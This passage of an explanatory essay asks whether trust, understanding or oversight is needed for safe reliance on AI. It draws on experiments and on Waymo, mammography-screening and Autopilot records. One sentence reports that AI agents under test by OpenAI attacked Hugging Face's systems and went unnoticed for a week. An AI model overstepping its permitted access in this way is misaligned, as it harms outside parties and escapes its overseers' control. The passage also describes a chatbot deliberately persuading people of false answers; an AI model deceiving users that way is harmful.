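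The result is also weaker than "necessary" suggests. With a yes-or-no outcome, the empty area is just the strip to the left of the lowest-scoring patient who improved, so a d of 0.167 means that this patient was a sixth of the way up the range. Among patients with an impairment score below 24, 31% still improved reliably. (Even that figure is uncertain, since the paper counts 127 improved patients in one place and 241 in another.)

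Random measurement errors have the opposite effect and can hide a condition that really is necessary. If a respondent with high trust ticks the wrong box, she may land in the corner of the plot that should be empty. ERIM's *Chapter 3 Data* states that the method, like any other, needs a good sample and valid and reliable scores.

### Who answered, and when

The neighbourhood study accepted only adults who had used one of the AI services in the previous 30 days. This suits a study of continued use, but it leaves out people who refused to start and people who gave up. If most people with low trust never start, the sample will contain few potential counterexamples, and the bound from the start of this section becomes very loose. People who stopped after a harmful error are also missing, so the sample may make the system look safer than it is.

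Surveying more willing users does little to show that a condition is necessary for safe reliance. Researchers would do better to look for the people most likely to be counterexamples, such as employees whose firm makes them use a tool they distrust. They would learn more from one verified case of safe reliance in that group than from another few hundred willing users.

Surveys carried out at one time can't show whether trust or safe use came first. If safe use produces trust, a survey can find no safe users with low trust even though nobody needed trust to begin with. Chen and Chen did better than most by asking about the system's qualities first, attachment four weeks later, and well-being and intentions four weeks after that. But all the participants had used the services before the first questionnaire, so earlier use could have shaped their opinions of the system. To establish the order,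 researchers would have to measure trust before people start using the system.

Most of the AI surveys measured trust or intentions, so an argument about safety needs further links, from intention to use and from use to safe reliance. When the variables are yes-or-no, if A is necessary for B and B is necessary for C, then A is necessary for C. Dul shows that this can fail when the variables have degrees. Suppose that people with no trust can get at most halfway up the scale of intention, and that this limit rises in a straight line to the top of the scale at full trust. Suppose also that people with no intention can get at most halfway up the scale of use, but that being halfway up the scale of intention is enough for full use. The two links have effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.125, so both would pass as necessary conditions. But someone with no trust can still get halfway up the scale of intention,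 which is enough for full use, so the effect size of trust on use through this chain is zero. Dul also shows that, in general, a chain's effect size can't exceed that of its weakest link.

### Removing inconvenient cases

Dul lets researchers correct or remove erroneous cases, but they may look harder for errors in the corner of the plot they expect to be empty than elsewhere. A researcher who deletes careless respondents only from that corner could make almost any condition look necessary.

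In the guide to data analysis, a case is an outlier if removing it changes d a lot. Some outliers set the ceiling line, and removing one makes d larger. Others set the edge of the scope. If one respondent with high trust has a far better outcome than anyone else, removing her lowers the top of the plot and can make d smaller.

The obvious remedy is to publish d with and without each removed case and explain the removal. Meneguzzo and Todisco repeated their analysis 462 times, leaving out a different patient each time, and d never fell below their minimum of 0.10. The result therefore didn't depend on any single patient in the data, but this check doesn't test the effect of removing people beforehand. SmartPLS, which makes statistics software, describes an extension by Becker and colleagues (2026) that measures how sensitive the results are to extreme patterns of answers.

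### Dul's standards and a checklist for readers

Hundreds of articles have used the method, and Dul acknowledges that their evidence for necessity "is not always convincing". His *SCoRe checklist* (2026) scores a study out of 100 on theory, the quality of its data and analysis, and reporting. A study needs 60 for publication, which it can reach only by meeting every "must-have" item.

His 2026 book also sets out eight measures of how well a ceiling line fits the data. For example, at least 95% of cases should lie on or below the line, and almost none should lie far above it. He treats fit as one part of credibility, which the book covers in its own chapter. But a good fit doesn't show whether a condition is necessary or only helpful. In the averaging example, for instance, the true ceiling is a perfectly straight line, and no case lies above it.

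Someone reading a ceiling-line study about AI could ask:

- How many respondents scored low on the condition? If there were n of them and none had the outcome, the true rate could still be about 3/n (somewhat less when n is small).
- Is d at least 0.1 as well as p below 0.05, and how much of the condition does the line require?
- Would a factor that merely helps give the same result? If so, what reason do the researchers give for thinking that nothing else can make up for its absence?
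- Did they measure safe reliance, or only trust, intentions or use?
- Did the outcome come from a different source than the condition, and do any questions about the outcome mention the condition?
- Did the sample include people who refused the system, gave it up, or had to use it against their wishes?
- Did the researchers measure the condition before people started using the system?
- Which cases did they remove, and what is d with those cases put back?

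## What controlled experiments show

An experimenter can remove a proposed condition for safe reliance, for instance by withholding an explanation from some participants at random or by running the AI without a checker, whereas a survey researcher needs people who lack it to turn up in the sample. The experimenter also knows the right answers and records what each participant does, so the results don't depend on people noticing their own mistakes.

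### What group averages can refute

A difference between group averages doesn't test necessity, as the example of the nurses and their triage tool showed. Comparing each group's average with the limit is more useful, because every group includes someone who does at least as well as the average and someone who does at least as badly. If people without the condition average fewer errors than the limit allows, at least one of them met the limit, so the condition isn't necessary for that task and limit. If people with the condition average more errors than the limit allows, at least one of them exceeded it, so the condition isn't sufficient. But if people without the condition average 8% errors and the limit is 5%, the comparison doesn't settle whether the condition is necessary, because some of them may still have met the limit.

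Researchers would have to look at individuals to settle such a case, but most experiments collect too few decisions from each person. Someone whose true error rate is 20% still gets ten out of ten decisions right about 11% of the time. A person would have to make 59 correct decisions in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that their error rate is below 5%. In the three experiments that matter most here, each participant made five, eight or ten decisions with the AI. Their mistakes were also harmless, so the rates below are rates of wrong answers, not of harm.

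Trust is harder to study than explanations because researchers cannot assign it to participants. They can change the AI's track record or tone to try to change trust, but either change may affect behaviour directly. For example, people who learn that an adviser is always wrong may stop following it simply because its advice leads to bad results.

### Giving and withholding explanations

Early results on explanations were mixed. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues compiled ten comparisons from five earlier studies. Explanations improved appropriate reliance in three comparisons, worsened it in three and made no difference in four. All five studies tested explanations that mark the features that contributed most to an output. These helped in two studies, did harm in two and had no effect in one.

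*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanations that chatbots write by default. The researchers asked 308 US adults eight two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with ChatGPT and another chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. An answer could come with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

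| Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 56% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 52% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 49% |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7, although they did slightly worse. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. That gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

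Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent.

For these questions, an explanation is not sufficient to meet any limit below about 50%. The experiment doesn't test whether an explanation is necessary, because people without one also made far too many errors. The task was also unusually hard. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, and participants did about as well as chance. These explanations give reasons why the answer is right but need not describe how the model reached it, so reading one may not improve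 someone's understanding of the system.

In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing knowledge of the mechanism. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which named features are present, such as "striped chest" in a bird photograph, and then calculates its answer from those features alone. A user who sees the list of features therefore sees part of how the model works. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model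 got wrong.

| Support | Right final answers, emails | Right final answers, birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and features that users could change | 83% | 83% |

The features made little difference overall. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw its features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. In the bird study, participants who changed the features at least once were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer. About a third of those who could change the features never did, so this gap may partly reflect motivation. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gap, since leaving out the people who never changed a feature made no difference in the email study.

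People who saw only the model's answer were wrong 19% of the time on emails and 21% on birds. Seeing the features is therefore not necessary for either task if the acceptable error rate is 25%, although that rate is too high for a fraud filter. People who saw the features were wrong 17% or 18% of the time, so seeing them is not sufficient to meet a limit of 10% or 5%. Neither study shows whether anyone would stay below 5% without seeing the features.

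### Telling people when the AI was wrong

The other kind of understanding is knowing when a system is likely to fail. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied whether people found out about the AI's errors, though it didn't directly teach them when to expect errors. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability by themselves. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false.

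The third of their four experiments involved 420 students. For about half, the chatbot argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions, and for the rest it argued for a wrong one each time. The fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot always argued against that answer. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the chatbot gave up their right answer.

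| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students saw the right answer after each question | Students never saw the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

(The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.)

Feedback protected students from a chatbot that had always been wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that had been right until its fifth answer. They knew how often it had erred, but they couldn't tell from this that the fifth answer would be wrong. A doctor faces the same risk when a good tool gets a bad software update. Knowing a system's past error rate is therefore not sufficient for safe reliance, at least when the system can change.

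Feedback wasn't necessary for rejecting a wrong answer, since 52% of the students who had unknowingly received four wrong answers rejected the fifth. But one rejection doesn't establish an error rate, so the experiment doesn't test whether people need feedback to keep their error rate within a limit. Participants also didn't learn what kinds of question the system gets wrong, which is the knowledge that matters most in practice. The chatbot was trying to mislead people, and an AI that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skilfully.

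### Whether trust scores match behaviour

The first two experiments by Jones and colleagues allow a direct comparison between trust and behaviour. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answers as they went along, while the 128 in the second did not. On the fifth question, which students had been unsure about, the chatbot again disagreed with them. Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation.

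| Record on the first four questions | Rating, with feedback | Followed on the fifth, with feedback | Rating, no feedback | Followed on the fifth, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
| Wrong every time | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

With feedback, ratings of the chatbot fell and fewer people followed it, but the drop in following was much smaller than the lowest average rating suggests. If that average was 2.5, at most about half of the group can have rated the chatbot at or above the midpoint of 4. Since 61% followed it, roughly a tenth of the group or more must have followed it despite rating it below the midpoint.

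That is decent evidence that reliance doesn't require trust, but two details weaken it. The students were so unsure about the fifth question that the researchers expected about 40% of them to switch answers by chance. The students also gave their ratings at the end, so some may have lost confidence only after they last followed the chatbot.

Without feedback, students thought that the chatbot with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the other two, but they followed all three about equally. A think-aloud and interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), similarly found students who complained about AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily.

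Other research finds that trust and reliance are related, but not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation. If both measures followed bell curves, about 28% of the people in the lowest quarter for trust would follow the AI more often than the median person. People with lower trust scores also used the underlying evidence more. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

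*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an AI's warmth and whether it was tailored to the user, to try to shift trust. In every version, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving of an expert's decision to rejecting it after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only confidence in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly. A one standard deviation increase in that confidence went with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in reliance. The study found no evidence that warmth or tailoring changed reliance by changing trust.

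Behaviour can also change without a measurable change in trust scores. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, seeing the model's features helped people resist its errors, but their overall trust scores did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only its answers. A company that tested the features with only a trust questionnaire would probably have concluded that they had no effect.

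None of this tests whether safe reliance requires trust. Testing that would require people with low trust scores who use a system often enough for researchers to compare their error rates with a limit. Trust is not sufficient for safe reliance, however. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which used GPT-5 and adults from a recruitment website, participants rated the reliability of a chatbot with a perfect record at 5.4 on average. On the last question, 90% of them followed it, although it argued for a wrong answer in about half of cases. Even if everyone who heard a right answer accepted it, about four in five of those who heard a wrong answer must have accepted it.

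### How often people catch wrong outputs

Suppose at most 5% of final yes-or-no decisions may be wrong. By the earlier formula, even a checker who accepts every right output has to catch 75% of the wrong ones if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 90% if it is right half the time.

Participants fell well short of these figures. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the AI was right half the time, participants caught between 17% and 32% of its errors, depending on the support they had. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people could question ChatGPT freely and ask it for sources. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in the end in nine of them. Participants did better in the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, where the AI was right 80% of the time. On emails, they caught 55% of its errors when they saw only its answer and 68% when they saw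 its features. On birds, those who could change the features caught 60%.

The checker may also not know the right answer, however carefully she checks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared over 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the items. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. Even someone who always knew which of the two answers to pick would have been wrong 22% of the time. When the researchers picked between the answers based on how confident the people and the AI were, they got 69.3% right, barely better than the AI alone.

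Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the 191 items on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right. Where they were wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from adopting good suggestions, and people caught few additional errors.

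In all these tasks, checks by laypeople are not sufficient to meet a 5% limit. Checks by experts might be sufficient, since a radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan knows far more about the subject than a layperson answering a graduate-level physics question.

One popular remedy for overreliance is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that it may reduce overreliance but requires more effort from users. The results seem to depend heavily on how it is done. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts meant to make people think about an AI's plan for a writing task. In the study's adjusted estimates, people who got a prompt about the plan's assumptions judged the AI's output less accurately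 than people who got no prompt. A "what if" prompt did slightly better than no prompt, and the two prompts together did worse. Only some of the differences in overreliance were statistically significant.

Thinking first is not sufficient. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, every student answered the final question alone, correctly and with great confidence, before any chatbot gave input. Two thirds of the students who then talked with a chatbot and saw it proved right four times in a row changed their minds. None of these experiments tested whether people need to think first to stay within a limit.

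### Taking the checker away

To test whether oversight is necessary, researchers have to run the AI without a human and compare the results with the limit. Many experiments include a group in which the AI works alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly concern human checking.

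The analysis expresses differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

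Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. Both tasks used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If at most 30% of answers may be wrong, the AI could sort hotel reviews alone, and adding a person would break the limit, so oversight is not necessary for that task and limit. If at most 15% of bird identifications may be wrong, only the human with AI would meet the limit. But this doesn't make oversight necessary for identifying birds in general, since a better AI might meet the limit alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which would explain why checking worked for birds and not for reviews.

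Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first one. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). That shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

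Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include a figure for the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people were needed. Even the 171 compare averages with each other rather than with a safety limit, so they don't show how often an AI would have been safe without supervision.

The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. The later result does not necessarily show that explanations have become better at exposing errors, because it compares people using AI with people working alone. In that comparison, an explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, will raise their accuracy whenever the AI is better than they are.

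Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task. They call this finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. As of 2024, only three of the experiments had divided tasks like this in advance. Most researchers had people check complete answers, and when the AI was better at the task than the people were, their checking often made the results worse than the AI's alone.

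## What records of deployed systems show

Systems in everyday use make far more decisions than an experimenter can collect, and some of their mistakes injure or kill people. Unlike the experiments, records of these systems can therefore test whether real harm stays within a limit when hardly anybody checks the AI.

### Why accident reports can't test necessity

Oversight is necessary for safe reliance only if every safe case has it. A counterexample would be a safe case without oversight, and an accident report can't provide one because it describes an unsafe case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents were probably responsible. Closer oversight might well have prevented the attack, but that doesn't show that oversight is necessary, because it would also be true if oversight only helped.

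Collecting more accident reports doesn't solve this, because they leave out the decisions that went well. Suppose a firm's AI makes a million decisions without a human check and causes nine accidents, while 10,000 decisions with a check lead to one. Nine of the ten accident reports will mention missing oversight, yet the accident rate is 9 per million without a check and 100 per million with one. (This wouldn't show that checks do harm either, since the firm may check only the hardest cases.)

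An accident under oversight shows that oversight does not prevent every accident. But safe reliance means keeping the rate of harm within a limit, so a single accident shows that oversight is insufficient for safe reliance only if that limit is zero. Testing any other limit requires data on how often people used the system as well as how often it did harm. The same data are needed for a safe record without oversight, the only kind of record that can refute the claim that oversight is necessary, because a week without a crash is very weak evidence of a low accident rate.

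### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the largest record of this kind. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
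| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human figures come from police records of crashes on surface streets in the same areas, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

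Waymo compiled this comparison itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, but it supplies the mileage voluntarily. The result for injuries would reverse only if Waymo had left out more than 800 injury crashes or driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims. The figure for serious injuries is less reliable because it rests on about three crashes, and Waymo marks the severity of a crash as unknown if it can't obtain the police report.

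Researchers outside the company found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After excluding incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer the figures, so Waymo's results may not be typical.

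If the limit is the crash rate of the average human driver in the same places, Waymo's cars are well within it for injury crashes. Riders didn't have to watch the road, or know how the system works or when it is likely to fail. So safe reliance under these conditions doesn't require oversight or understanding by the user. The record can't show whether trust is necessary, because people who distrust driverless cars can avoid them.

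A stricter limit could change the conclusion, because the average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Waymo says that figures for how far sober, attentive people drive are not readily available. It also hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. By the 3/n rule, even no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would be compatible with a true rate of one per 90 million miles.

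### The remote staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Staff respond to requests for information from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously, and a car can reject their suggestions. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which left less than two minutes of staff time per ride. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, though Waymo says this has never happened outside training.

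This is much less oversight than a driver provides, but nobody outside the industry knows how much the cars depend on it. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to say (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*). *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the robotaxi and the remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Waymo's crash rates measure that combination, so they refute the claim that the user must oversee the car, but they can't show that the car would be as safe without remote assistance.

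Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact remote staff in time. If that always worked, the cars would need remote help to finish some trips but not to stay safe. Markey's office objects that a car may need remote guidance to pull over safely.

Remote help can also cause errors, just as the nurse in the earlier calculation sometimes rejected correct outputs. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had said their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

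### Beyond the conditions in the record

The crash comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a meaningful result, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that California barred the company's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and issued a recall while it was still working on the remedy. It said that none of the incidents involved a crash or an injury. The good record on surface streets did not show that the software could handle a closed freeway lane.

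Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars near school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is examining whether a software fix failed, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The school district and the regulator noticed the problem and acted on it, so riders didn't have to notice it themselves.

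### Mammograms read by one radiologist

Driverless cars remove the user's oversight almost completely. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, removed only part of that oversight, but it had a better comparison group and a safety limit that the researchers set in advance.

In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, about nine tenths of the total, and two read the rest.

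The primary outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The limit was 20% more interval cancers than in standard screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

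| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 0.88 times as common with AI screening as with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial gives good evidence that AI screening stayed within the limit, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Establishing this took more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, because only about one or two women in 1,000 developed an interval cancer.

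A second radiologist is therefore not necessary for most mammograms, given this AI and this limit. The women's trust or understanding can't have been necessary either, since they didn't know whether AI had sorted their scans. But a radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. They looked at each scan before seeing any marks the AI had placed on it, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. After 80,000 women had been screened, the researchers also checked that screening with AI was finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women, the minimum they had set for safety.

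The trial doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring scans, but a rough estimate is possible. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening had a score of 10. If this held in MASAI, between 34 and 44 of the 338 cancers would have scored lower, and screening would have missed them without a reader. If all of them had surfaced before the next screening, interval cancers would have risen from 82 to at least 116, above the limit of about 112. Many would probably have taken longer to surface, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the remaining reader was necessary to stay within the limit. It does suggest that removing the last reader would be much riskier than removing the second.

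The results come from one version of one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one team of mostly experienced radiologists. A clinic with less experienced radiologists can't assume that one of them would get the same results.

### Drivers who should have been watching

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

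Investigators had enough data on 109 of these frontal crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the driver could have seen it for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those 59, for at least ten. Investigators could also establish how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

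These drivers could correct the system, and they met Tesla's criteria for supervising it. An earlier NHTSA document describes 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. Most of the drivers appeared to comply with the car's checks for hands on the wheel, and nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the collision. Requiring supervision and checking for signs of it is therefore not sufficient to prevent avoidable crashes.

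A driver who isn't looking at the road arguably isn't overseeing the car, so these crashes could be classed as accidents without oversight. But oversight would then require attention, which a company has trouble detecting, rather than compliance with a rule that it can enforce. Attention wouldn't always have been sufficient either. In eight of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, and an attentive driver might only have made the crash less severe. Counting only successful checks as oversight would make oversight sufficient by definition.

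NHTSA also thinks the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much, and the closing summary of its review says that the car's firm control and ease of use invited greater confidence. In another 55 crashes, drivers seem to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering, for instance by turning the wheel too hard, while the automatic speed control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed within five seconds. The drivers may not have known that they were now steering, a much more basic gap in understanding than not knowing when the system is likely to fail.

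These findings don't give a crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA says gaps in the data leave the actual rate with Autopilot uncertain. NHTSA judged the system defective because so many of the crashes were avoidable. The findings therefore can't show whether supervised drivers stayed within a given limit. They also can't show that a driverless Waymo is safer than a supervised Tesla, because the two systems differ in too many other ways, including where people use them.

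### Does someone have to watch?

In all three cases, somebody other than the user also had some control over the system.

| | Waymo | MASAI | Autopilot before the 2023 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Rider has no duty to supervise | Radiologist reads every scan | Driver has to supervise constantly |
| Operator or developer | Tests software before release; remote staff answer the car's requests | Clinic adds a second reader for the highest scores | Tesla sets the checks on drivers' attention |
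| Outside the company or clinic | NHTSA collects crash reports; California can restrict where the cars drive | Researchers' interim safety check, in the trial only | NHTSA investigates crashes |

These records don't refute the claim that someone has to oversee an AI, but only because none of them tests it. They include no unsupervised system that could have provided a counterexample, partly because authorities rarely let a system that could kill people run with nobody watching, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require oversight of high-risk systems.

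Safe reliance on AI probably does not always require oversight. An office might still use a spam filter whose maker has gone out of business, with nobody checking the spam folder or tracking mistakes. If the filter loses one real message in 10,000 and the office can tolerate one in 1,000, the office is relying on it safely.

The claim is more plausible for cars and medicine, where the limit is strict and conditions change. Roadworks appear, companies update their software, and fixes don't always work. A system that was within the limit last year may exceed it this year, and someone has to notice before it can be corrected. A system that detects its own failures and stops might not need someone watching for this, but somebody would first have to establish that it stops reliably.

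Reliance can be safe without anyone having good reason to think so, as with the nurse who relies on her tool because she likes its logo. But to know that a car's crash rate is within the limit, someone has to count the crashes or have other good evidence. IIHS concludes that the current US data collection system isn't good enough to monitor driverless cars continuously as they spread.

Moving oversight from the user to an institution also changes what it can prevent. A driver may have five seconds to avoid a truck, while a regulator can wait for a pattern to emerge. But the crashes that NHTSA examined in detail began in 2018, and Tesla didn't file its recall until December 2023. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey wants federal oversight of the remote staff too, but the regulator still wouldn't supervise each decision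 directly. Such oversight can reduce the rate of errors that each do limited harm. If one error could exceed the limit by itself, a person or a software safeguard has to stop it when it happens.
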